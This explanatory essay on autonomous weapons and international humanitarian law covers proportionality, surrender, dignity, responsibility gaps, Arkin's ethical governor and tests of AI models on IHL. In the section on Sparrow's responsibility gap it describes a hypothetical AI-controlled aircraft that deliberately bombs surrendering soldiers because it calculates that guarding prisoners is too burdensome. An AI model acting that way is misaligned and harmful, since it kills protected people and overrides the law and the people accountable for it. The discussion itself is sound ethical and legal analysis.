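Suppose the crew of the armoured-vehicle weapon launches it while an enemy column is racing towards a bridge. The defenders must hold the bridge until evening, and stopping a single tank might save their position. An officer might accept some risk to a family in a farmhouse beside the road. Forty minutes later, the defenders have withdrawn and destroyed the bridge, and the weapon finds a tank next to the farmhouse. The risk to the family is the same as before, but destroying the tank would achieve far less, so the strike may have become disproportionate. Better sensors on the weapon wouldn't help, because the information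 about the withdrawal is at headquarters.

States also disagree about what belongs in the comparison. Australia, France, Germany, Britain and several others assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its parts. The ICRC accepts this for concerted strikes with a defined aim. If loitering weapons attack several radars to break up an air-defence system, the value of each strike may reflect its contribution to that result. If the strikes are not connected in this way, users must assess the advantage of each one separately. The weapon's software cannot determine whether the strikes in an operation share such an aim.

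According to Sari, a military has three ways to meet the duty once the weapon has chosen a target. It can return the decision to a person, but this slows the attack and requires a working link that carries enough sensor data for that person to judge the surroundings. It can automate the judgment, but almost everyone agrees that current AI systems are not capable of it. Or it can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk of civilian harm. This is technically less demanding, but it severely limits the weapon's usefulness, particularly since barns, fences and wells are civilian objects too and are much harder to avoid than people. As the bridge example shows, the weapon will also fail to break off if it does not detect the civilians inside a building.

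Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The ICRC concludes that people must be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. If the design does not allow this, the ICRC wants an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism with a backup. Attackers who can choose among several targets of similar military value must pick the one that endangers civilians least. A weapon that ranks three tanks by military importance alone would not implement this rule.

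A weapon's legality can also depend on what other weapons are available. The ICRC points out that attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. If another available weapon would allow a person to stop a mistaken strike, or leave time to warn civilians, the law may require the attackers to use it instead. In that case, improving the autonomous weapon alone could not make that attack lawful. Supporters of autonomy can also invoke this rule, since it would favour an autonomous weapon that offered a feasible way to harm fewer civilians.

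### Surrender, injury and public conscience

IHL forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, or who are defenceless because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. A soldier can gain this protection within seconds. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed sign of surrender. Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as a surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one preparing to shoulder a weapon.

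A civilian's protection from attack can also depend on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell the weapons remains protected, but one who is taking them to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and loses protection for as long as that participation lasts, even though the two may look the same to an observer.

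The ICRC doubts that armies could use autonomous weapons against people in realistic combat without a significant risk of breaking the law, which is why it proposes a ban. It adds that using them in swarms or otherwise at scale could amount to a denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. This would happen if the weapons could not recognise surrender or helplessness and so kept striking soldiers who were already out of the fight.

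Aiming at vehicles reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A tank crew may climb out with their hands up while the weapon is already diving. A person watching would have to call off the strike if they could. If nobody is watching and the sensor registers only the shape of the hull, the surrender never becomes apparent to anyone. It would be perverse if an army could escape the duty to cancel an attack by using a weapon that detects less. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have made feasible.

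Where no treaty covers a case, the Martens clause, proposed in 1899, leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can forbid a weapon by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. The ICRC sets aside both the clause and the ethical objections to autonomous weapons in its legal analysis. The clause can support an argument for restraint, but it is more useful to people deciding whether to write a new rule than to engineers building to the existing ones, who could not derive a confidence threshold or a time limit from it.

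### A radar in a city

In mid-2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published 43 scenarios for working through these duties in concrete settings. Each comes with legal questions but no answers, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) sets many of them in a fictional war between two states, Alpha and Beta. Users can test an existing weapon against a scenario, or start from the intended effect and the legal duties and work back to specifications such as sensing accuracy, human override or the precision of a geographical boundary. They then vary conditions such as civilian presence or communications and see whether their conclusions still hold.

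One scenario, AIR-301, concerns a strike on enemy air defences in the city of Beta Prime. Suppose Alpha considers using a Harpy-type weapon. Distinction is relatively easy, because a hostile air-defence radar is a military objective by nature and its signal identifies it well. Proportionality is much harder, because a receiver tuned to radar signals cannot detect a block of flats beside the antenna.

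Alpha's planners could require a camera and a link so that an officer can examine the surroundings before each strike. They could confine the weapon to districts they have good reason to believe are empty, though the boundary must then be accurate to within a street or so. Or they could use a weapon that a person aims. If they then assume adverse rather than favourable communications, the camera helps only if the weapon holds its fire whenever the link fails. If they assume that civilian presence is uncertain, confining the weapon to those districts may no longer be acceptable either.

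None of this makes the weapon unlawful in itself. The same machine might be acceptable over an empty ridge in the Sigma Mountains, in the same fictional war. The law restricts where Alpha may use it, but does not settle whether Alpha should pay for the camera, accept a weapon that is useless in cities, or buy something else. Persi Paoli and colleagues also suggest asking whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect. Supporters and critics can both reasonably ask this, and they need data on both weapons to answer it.

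### Is the existing law enough?

The ICRC agrees with Russia and the United States that existing law imposes strict limits. It says that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already produce many of the restrictions it recommends. It still wants a treaty, mainly because states disagree about which limits follow from the present rules, and developers and users need a clear answer. It also fears that armies are loosening the conditions under which they use these weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that supporters of a treaty in the GGE add that states developed the core rules when only humans made the judgments those rules require.

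The ICRC has a good historical argument, because weapons treaties can be specific enough to build from. A 1907 convention required naval contact mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other things, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. An engineer can check a design against these requirements, which nobody could do with the word "excessive".

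States that prefer existing law have serious replies. According to Sari, several delegations object that "human judgement and control" means different things to different governments, is too vague and does not clearly reflect any present rule. Adding it could make the law less certain. Some also worry that a broad definition would restrict weapons that armies already use lawfully. And a treaty might not settle the disagreements that matter most. Persi Paoli and colleagues cite earlier UNIDIR research that found many disputes about IHL and autonomous weapons grew out of much older differences in legal interpretation. The disagreement between Britain and Norway about doubt, for example, did not arise from autonomous weapons.

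That last reply is a good reason not to expect too much of a treaty, but it also undermines the idea that legal compliance alone can direct design. If governments have long disagreed about how much doubt is acceptable or how to measure military advantage, telling an engineer to "comply with IHL" leaves those decisions to someone else. A treaty could settle some design questions, such as time limits, permitted target types and what a weapon does when it loses its communications link. National policy could settle them too, so a government can consistently reject new international rules and still give its engineers detailed instructions. The Pentagon already does this through Directive 3000.09.

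## What do human dignity and responsibility demand of the design?

A weapon could comply with every rule of IHL and still face moral objections. Some critics argue that a machine wrongs the people it kills, even if they are lawful targets, because it cannot grasp what a life is worth. Others worry that when a machine kills someone unlawfully, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the death. Campaigners often raise dignity and responsibility together, but if the dignity argument is sound, armies should not build some weapons at all, whereas most worries about responsibility call for changes to the weapons they do build.

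### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, who succeeded Alston as UN special rapporteur, raised the question of dignity in his 2013 report to the United Nations. The philosopher Asaro (2012) had defended a firm answer a year earlier in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is permissible to kill someone in war only if a human being has considered whether to take that life and has accepted the moral cost of taking it.
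2. Software cannot do this for anyone, because it has no understanding of death or of the value of a life.
3. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, no human being has considered whether to kill that person.
4. An autonomous weapon therefore wrongs the people it kills, whatever its error rate.

The conclusion covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Heyns calls the matter "an overriding consideration", meaning that if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, technical competence cannot make it right. He left open whether it is wrong. Asaro thinks it clearly is, because a machine is not a responsible person, and officers may delegate the authority to kill only to another responsible person, whom they must then supervise.

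Asaro would reject a computer program that reached court verdicts even if it made fewer mistakes than judges, because due process includes the right to question how a rule applies to one's own case and to appeal to human understanding. He thinks IHL works in a similar way, since it requires soldiers to deliberate about the lives at stake instead of giving them a formula.

The comparison is imperfect, because IHL permits a sniper to shoot an enemy soldier asleep in a trench without a hearing. The dignity argument must therefore be about the attacker, and require that somebody think before killing. Heyns gives a good reason to require this. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of compassion when the rules would let them kill, and a machine designed to meet the legal minimum will never do so.

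O'Connell goes further in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that a decision to kill by any human being, however emotionally impaired, respects the victim more than mechanised killing does. This is hard to accept, because a guard who shoots a prisoner out of hatred fully understands that he is ending a life, and that seems to make the killing worse. An attacker's ability to grasp the value of a life matters most to a potential victim when it might lead the attacker not to shoot.

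Insisting on human decisions could also lead to more civilian deaths if machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a claim the next section examines. Heyns accepts that his question would remain even then. Asaro responds that an army with excellent recognition software should use it to advise a person, who would still make the decision. That would preserve much of the benefit when the operator has time and a working link, but not when the enemy is jamming the signal.

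### Artillery and mines

The best reply to the dignity argument is that older weapons fail the same test. A shell cannot grasp the value of a life, and the gunner may never see the people it kills. An army that shells a wood at night does not consider each soldier in it. If the first premise requires individual consideration, it also rules out much ordinary artillery fire. If a general decision to shell the wood is enough, it is unclear why a general decision to send an autonomous weapon over the same wood is not.

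Defenders of the argument largely accept the comparison with mines. Heyns lists the delegation of killing to machines among the reasons for the landmine ban, and Asaro describes mines as precursors of autonomous weapons. Their position is consistent, but the ban gives the argument limited support. States prohibited anti-personnel mines in 1997 largely because of the harm they did to civilians, and the treaty does not cover mines designed for vehicles.

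Artillery differs from an autonomous weapon because a gunner decides to strike a particular place at a particular moment, and nothing afterwards involves choosing between people. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses only a category of target, and software then determines that the person in front of the sensor belongs to it. Asaro believes a human must make that determination.

That difference is real, but it is one of degree. An officer who launches a weapon for ten minutes over a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships may know more about who will die than the gunner does. An officer who sends a weapon over a town for a week, with a target profile for armed men, knows almost nothing about who will die. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search for people over wide areas and long periods, and much weaker where the user has in effect already chosen the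 target.

### Which weapons would dignity exclude?

Asaro would base a treaty on the principle that taking a human life requires an informed human decision about that life "in each and every use of force". This principle would exclude the armoured-vehicle weapon, because it could kill a tank's crew without such a decision. Its designers could not make it acceptable by raising the confidence requirement, fitting a better camera or running more trials, however rarely it then mistook a tractor for a tank.

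Designers could satisfy the principle by adding an approval step that no crew can switch off, or by restricting the weapon to targets with nobody inside. A Phalanx gun that shoots down missiles would raise little difficulty, and Asaro allows that a treaty might exempt missile defences. The approval step must also require more than pressing a button. Asaro points out that a poorly trained person who approves a rapid stream of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton.

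Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a narrower ban that would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. The armoured-vehicle weapon could be allowed if its users can predict what it will do. But anyone who supports the narrower ban on grounds of dignity has to explain why a tank's crew has a weaker claim to protection than the infantry walking beside it. One possible explanation draws on Human Rights Watch's objection that algorithms reduce people to data points. A profile for tanks describes vehicles and contains no data about people, which is a real distinction but may matter little to the crew.

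### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists if a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow (2007) made the best-known argument for such a gap in *Killer Robots*. He starts from the premise that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death in war. He thinks attackers owe this to their enemies as a minimum of respect, and to the relatives of the dead, who are entitled to know who killed their family member and why. If nobody could be held responsible, prosecuting war crimes would become pointless. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths, but he thinks armies should not use a weapon that typically causes such deaths.

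Sparrow then imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no mistake, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Prosecutors would charge a human who did this with a war crime, so he asks who should stand trial.

The programmers should be held responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. If the machine also learns from experience, it may do things that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

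The commander seems a better candidate, because officers already answer for shells that land off target. Sparrow agrees that they should answer for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he is imagining a machine that really chooses its own targets. The more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish an officer who did not control its choices.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer, and he doubts that machines ever will suffer in the relevant sense. If they did, they would be moral persons, and losing one in battle would matter as much as losing a human soldier, so armies would no longer have their main reason for sending machines to fight.

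Sparrow's machine resembles a child soldier, who makes real choices but cannot fully answer for them. An army could simply declare the commander responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would be unjust to the commander instead of the victims. He concludes that using such machines in war is unethical.

The argument depends on the machine having its own aims. Sparrow himself says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The same is true of the armoured-vehicle weapon, which compares sensor readings with a profile that people approved. If it hits a tractor, something malfunctioned, or people built, tested or used it badly, or they accepted a known error rate.

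Criminal law could leave a gap even with these simpler weapons. Human Rights Watch (2015) warned that autonomous weapons might do things that would be crimes if someone had intended them, when nobody had. Commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Heyns questioned whether they would understand a weapon's programming well enough to be held liable. He also saw problems with civil claims, because a vast number of people help to build such a weapon and probably none understands how all its parts interact. Victims would also have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so.

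### Can people close the gap?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that Sparrow's responsibility gap would exist even for very advanced machines, and they use his own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, armed abducted children and sent them to kill. The children's limited responsibility does not reduce his. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone not competent to perform it, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and stay at home. On this view, the officers and politicians who deploy a machine that is nearly but not fully competent are responsible for its unjust killings. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also thinks the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

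This is convincing about Kony, who wanted the killings, but less so about a captain who launches a weapon that her defence ministry has bought, tested and approved. By deploying it, she accepts responsibility for the risks she knew about or should have known about. But suppose testers told her that it hits the wrong vehicle once in 200 strikes, and it hits ten wrong vehicles in a day. Much of the blame then probably belongs to someone else. It is fair to hold a commander responsible for a weapon's risks only if she has been told honestly what they are.

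In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Robillard also rejects Sparrow's gap, and he finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. He thinks the argument for the gap rests on an incoherent assumption. The argument seems to require that the machine's decisions be real enough to excuse everyone else without making the machine responsible. If the machine is not a true agent, one can trace its "decision" back to the people who programmed it to strike under those conditions.

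Machine learning complicates this reply because nobody writes the exact rule that a trained system applies. But people choose the training data, test the system and approve it, and they can answer for doing so carelessly. A more serious difficulty is that hundreds of people may share the responsibility, each with a small part of it and no view of the whole.

Simpson and Müller add that a death for which nobody is to blame is not always an injustice. Suppose engineers build a bridge for vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible. But if the cause is rainfall expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to make the bridge strong enough could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability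 the tolerance level. They want public authorities to regulate the design and manufacture of autonomous weapons similarly, and they think the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly.

Bridges are a convenient example because the people they put at risk mostly benefit from them. A farmer whose tractor looks like a tank from above gains nothing from a foreign army's weapon and never agreed to the danger. Simpson and Müller recognise that the conditions for imposing risks on people without their consent are controversial, but they argue that some autonomous weapons would meet the requirements of fairness.

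Their approach also requires a lot of record-keeping. As they point out, one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether a malaria drug stays within a limit of 1 case in 1,000. Similarly, one strike on a tractor cannot show whether a weapon stays within a limit of 1 wrongful strike in 200. The army has to count what its weapons hit, including the strikes that nobody complains about.

### What an investigator would need

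If these replies succeed, responsibility requires designers to make it possible to find the responsible people, but it does not require a ban on autonomous weapons. Heyns suggested that states could permit such weapons only if armies assigned responsibility in advance, installed recording devices and reviewed all footage whenever a weapon killed someone, soldier or civilian. The last condition matters because an army that reviews only the strikes it already suspects will miss problems in the others.

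Suppose the armoured-vehicle weapon destroys a tractor and kills the driver. An investigator would have at least five questions.

| Question | What the system must preserve | Who might have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the target profile fit tractors as well as tanks? | The version in use, its test results and the name of the person who approved it | Developers, testers or the approving official |
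| Was the confidence requirement too low for farmland? | The setting, who chose it and when | The officer who chose it |
| Did the weapon stay within its operating limits? | The authorised area and duration, and the weapon's position over time | The officer who set the limits, or the manufacturer if the weapon strayed |
| What did the weapon detect? | The sensor readings and the closeness of the match | The manufacturer, if a sensor failed |
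| Could anyone have stopped the strike? | What the screen showed, when the link worked and which commands the operator sent | The operator, or whoever designed the display |

Recording who made each decision is as important as recording sensor readings. If the mission file lists only "the brigade" as having authorised the flight, or if the whole crew shares one password, investigators can trace the decision only to a group. Designers can require each person to sign for the settings they choose, make the weapon reject any mission with unsigned settings, and make any later change to the log visible.

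Loitering weapons destroy themselves when they strike, along with any data stored on board. The settings and approvals can remain at the launcher, since the crew enters them before the flight. The final sensor readings must either come back by radio or survive the explosion in a hardened recorder, which adds weight and expense. If an enemy jams the radio, the army may lose the readings from the same strikes that nobody could watch. It could accept this loss or forbid any strike it could not reconstruct, but forbidding them would make the weapon much less useful in a war with heavy jamming.

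### Advance control directives

A record of what happened is easier to judge if someone wrote down beforehand what was supposed to happen. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" before they deploy systems that act too fast for people to follow, so slowly that attention wanders, or in numbers too large to track. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state the treatments they would refuse if they lost the ability to decide.

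The commander would begin by working through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow fast engagements down and speed slow ones up, so that people had time to reason about each decision. They would then settle what the system may and may not do in each scenario. The directive would set out:

- what the system can do and the conditions it needs;
- the missions that the commander authorises, and the legal obligations that apply;
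- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
- which records the system will keep for review after the mission.

The system would act within the directive while it was out of contact and send its records once communications resumed. Senior officers would generally have to understand the directives of the systems under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying them. Part of this already exists in Australia, which in 2019 described a system of control that runs from a weapon's design to the decision to use it and requires an auditable record of decisions.

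Devitt takes a condition from medicine. A patient's directive loses validity if doctors gave misleading or insufficient information. Similarly, commanders who receive only part of the facts are not fully responsible for what they sign. Without this condition, a directive could make a scapegoat of an officer who signed it without really understanding the system. Some theories of meaningful human control contain a similar requirement, known as the tracing condition.

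The medical precedent is also discouraging. Devitt cites extensive evidence that care directives do not affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change rapidly, and it is extremely hard to discuss every situation in enough depth beforehand. She replies that armies can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. But a machine that cannot depart from its instructions also cannot detect when they no longer make sense. In the earlier bridge example, a directive could forbid strikes on the column once the defenders have withdrawn, but the weapon would need a working link to find out that they had.

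### What records cannot settle

A weapon's log can be accurate and still not reveal a mistake. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck, but the enemy has set up cardboard wheels to deceive it. The log would record the 95% confidence, and investigators would need evidence from outside the weapon, such as photographs or witnesses, to learn that there was no truck.

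Records may also fail to explain a strike. O'Connell stresses that even the programmers of a learning system may be unable to say how it reaches its decisions. An investigator could perhaps tell the tractor driver's family that the vehicle closely matched a profile approved by a named colonel, but not why it matched. The family would know who was responsible but only part of the reason for the strike, and Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know both.

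Records also don't determine how to divide the blame. Perhaps the developers trained the system on too few pictures of tractors, an official accepted thin test results, and an officer in a hurry chose a low confidence threshold. Deciding what each of them should have known requires a judgment about professional standards, which armies would do well to write down before the first accident. Even with written standards, an army can keep flawless logs and classify all of them. Compulsory review would help, especially if the reviewer came from outside the unit that launched the weapon and held a copy of the log.

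## Could the weapon itself be made to follow the rules?

Records help hold people accountable after an unlawful strike. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin wanted to prevent such strikes by building the rules of war into the weapon. He starts from a principle of least harm, which allows an army to use an autonomous weapon if it would break the law less often than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that machines could behave better than people, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

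The principle appeals to people who care mainly about how many civilians die, and it gives designers a standard to beat. But it depends on facts about both soldiers and machines that nobody has yet established.

### What soldiers do

Arkin gives several reasons to expect machines to do better than soldiers. A robot doesn't get angry, and it does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier might shoot first. It could also combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and a robot need not do the same. Arkin cites this tendency as a probable factor in 1988, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Robots working beside soldiers might also report crimes that the soldiers would keep quiet about.

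His main evidence about people comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all of them should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

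These figures show that training doesn't reliably produce lawful attitudes and that anger makes conduct worse. They are much weaker evidence of unlawful killing, because the 10% includes kicks and broken property, and they don't measure how often a machine would mistake a tractor for a tank. The respondents were also troops on the ground, among a population that included people trying to kill them. The armoured-vehicle weapon would more likely replace a gunner or drone operator some distance away, whose worst errors may come from poor information rather than rage.

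Some of Arkin's evidence weakens his case. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have questioned the 15% figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, replacing them with machines removes that reluctance as well as the anger.

Arkin also lists revenge, looting and genocide among the reasons people kill civilians, and observes that current AI doesn't think this way. But an officer with one of these motives could still act on it by writing a target profile that includes civilians.

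The principle also needs a clear measure. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 strikes and 2% of them, or 20, are unlawful. An autonomous weapon halves the rate to 1%, but it is cheap and spares the army's own troops, so commanders make 3,000 strikes with it, of which 30 are unlawful. More civilians may die even though the rate has fallen. An army applying the principle of least harm would have to track the total number of unlawful strikes as well as the rate.

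### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed a prototype safeguard called the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it withholds fire unless the proposal passes four checks:

1. The system has identified the target with enough confidence. Officers set the required level before the mission.
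2. The attack breaks no prohibition. Some prohibitions come from the law of war and apply on every mission. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may fire. A single breach is enough to stop the attack.
3. At least one order requires the attack. Permission alone is not enough.
4. The expected civilian harm is acceptable given the target's military importance. The governor looks for the permitted option that would do the least harm, and withholds fire if even that would do too much.

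The third check is stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack many targets without being ordered to. It prevents a weapon from striking a target merely because it is lawful and within reach.

In one of the team's simulations, an unmanned aircraft finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside the authorised area, the system has identified them with confidence, and the orders require attacks on such gatherings. The control software proposes a strike. The governor checks the facts against its prohibitions and blocks the strike, because one rule prohibits attacking targets close to cultural property and the cemetery counts as such property. The estimate of civilian harm plays no part in this decision. The governor reports the rule to the operator, and the aircraft resumes its mission.

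The rule is cruder than the law, under which fighters do not become immune by standing near a monument, but it errs towards restraint. The simulation supplied a correct identification and a map showing the cemetery, so it tested the governor's logic but not its perception. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, trace the example to a September 2006 news report that American forces had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral, so the governor matched restraint that people had already shown.

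People can overrule the governor. Two authorised people must each send a separate command to make the weapon fire when the governor prohibits it, after reading which rules they are about to break. The system logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop an attack without giving a reason. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override that permits fire, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

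That advice seems right, and their logic table gives another reason for it. In the table, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If the governor withdrew its permission just before an operator tried to stop the attack, the override would restore it. The rule requiring two people should catch this, but a command that can only stop an attack is safer.

There is little sign that armed forces adopted the design. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback", although the Defense Department kept talking to him.

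### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin's governor attempts too much, because software that reasons about everything the law permits, including proportionality, has many opportunities to reach a wrong conclusion and kill someone. They propose giving the machine a much smaller role, an approach they call minimally-just AI. A person chooses the target and orders the strike. The weapon may abort if it detects something protected that the planners did not expect, such as a red cross, a hospital or a person surrendering, but it never starts an attack or picks a different target.

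A weapon with only this function is not autonomous, but the armoured-vehicle weapon could include the same check. The two designs would then handle its difficult cases as follows.

| What the weapon finds | With Arkin's governor | With a refusal-only check |
|---|---|---|
| An armoured ambulance with a red cross | Withholds fire if it recognises the emblem | Aborts if it recognises the emblem |
| A tank crew climbing out with their hands up | Withholds fire if it recognises the surrender | Aborts if it recognises the surrender |
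| A tank beside an occupied farmhouse | Estimates the harm and may withhold fire | Does not intervene, because a farmhouse has no protective sign |
| A tractor that it confidently identifies as a tank | Allows the strike | Allows the strike |

Refusal-only designs mostly fail in tolerable ways. If the check misses a red cross, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the check, and if it detects one that isn't there, the army loses a shot. Even people who disagree about autonomous weapons can therefore easily support the proposal. However, planners might look less carefully for hospitals if they expect the weapon to detect them, and a munition that aborts in flight may still do harm where it lands.

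One objection is that enemies will paint red crosses on their tanks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime, that armies can check suspicious emblems against the Red Cross's own information, and that the weapon reacts only to unexpected signs. The strike can proceed if planners have examined a false emblem and still judge the target lawful. The weapon also logs each refusal for later review. Galliott and Scholz acknowledge experiments in which altered road signs fooled image-recognition software, but cite a later study in which a different kind of recognition system made no errors. They accept that more research is needed.

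The design's main weakness is that most of what the law protects carries no emblem. A refusal-only check would be well worth having because it might prevent a strike on a marked clinic, but it would do little to protect a family in an ordinary house.

### Do the checks work if the machine sees badly?

These rules depend on what the sensors and recognition software report. A prohibition on attacking hospitals does not protect a hospital that the system has labelled a barracks. Arkin assumes that machines will eventually recognise targets well enough, and he lists better discrimination between combatants and civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain. The German research institute GIGA holds that autonomous weapons cannot reliably make that distinction, particularly in cities. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a blog article, describes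 how biased assumptions about enemies, such as those about people who use prepaid phone cards, can lead a system to identify civilians as threats. The governor would let such an error through as a confident identification.

Arkin can reply that a machine with no fear of death can wait, or look again, until it has identified the target with high confidence. That helps when the system detects its own uncertainty, but not when it assigns high confidence to a wrong identification. Designers can also load the positions of known hospitals in advance so that the weapon relies less on recognition, though this works only for buildings, not for ambulances or people. The objection is much weaker for a few distinctive targets in places without civilians. It is strongest for weapons that target people, because whether a person is a lawful target may depend on their intentions.

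### Who fills in the table?

Proportionality has no agreed scale, so Arkin's team had to invent one. Their prototype ranks a target's military importance from 1 to 5 and sorts expected civilian harm into none, low, medium and high. Rank 2 justifies only low harm, while rank 5 can justify high harm. In another simulation, the governor approves a strike on a convoy that spares a hospital and a block of flats but might kill the people in a parked taxi. The team rightly called its values hypothetical, because nobody could derive from the law how much civilian harm each rank justifies.

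One reply is that commanders have no agreed scale either, and a written table at least lets lawyers criticise the trade-off before anyone dies. Drinkall (2025) explains in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that military doctrine already uses numerical values for civilian casualties. This is a fair defence of writing limits down, but a weaker one of letting software apply them alone, because a target's importance can drop sharply while the weapon is in the air, as it did after the defenders destroyed their bridge.

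### What mathematics rules out

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (2014) that no machine could always choose rightly, even with perfect information. They rely on the halting problem. No computer program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

To prove this, suppose someone had a checker that always gave the right answer. They could use it to write a contrary program, which takes any program's code and uses the checker to find whether that program would stop when run on its own code. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When run on its own code, the contrary program would therefore stop if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist.

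Englert and colleagues describe a moral problem that a robot cannot always solve. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, and the robot must decide whether to detain her. It should detain her if the software can ever send a train towards workers on the line, and otherwise let her go. Even with the complete code and unlimited time, the robot may be unable to tell, because the code might send a train that way only if some long calculation finishes, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a calculation will finish. In their military version, armed drones inspect the software of self-driving convoys and may use force only if the software is malicious.

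The theorem is sound, but it does little to weaken Arkin's argument. It refutes the claim that a machine could get every possible case right, and Arkin claims only that machines could do better than soldiers. A weapon looking for tanks does not have to analyse arbitrary computer code. Englert and colleagues concede that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and they do not claim that people would solve them.

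The result matters more to the people who approve weapons. They cannot have a tool that certifies every program a manufacturer might write, but they can insist on programs simple enough to verify. Englert and colleagues would prefer that nobody built these weapons, but they recommend that manufacturers supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. Arkin's governor suits this approach fairly well, because its rules are explicit and don't use opaque machine learning. But such a proof could show only that the governor withholds fire whenever its data include a hospital. Checking whether the data include every hospital would still require trials.

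### How well do current AI models apply the law?

Arkin's team wrote the governor's rules by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read the law and a description of a battlefield, so they might one day do the governor's job more flexibly. Researchers have begun to test them on IHL, mostly as possible advisers to commanders.

The easiest test is whether a model refuses a plainly unlawful request. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of explanatory refusals, at 80%. The paper treats the results as evidence that leading models can recognise and reject overtly unlawful requests, but calls this ability brittle. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests knowledge of the rules with 519 multiple-choice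 questions drawn from American military doctrine. The 21 models tested varied substantially and showed systematic failures.

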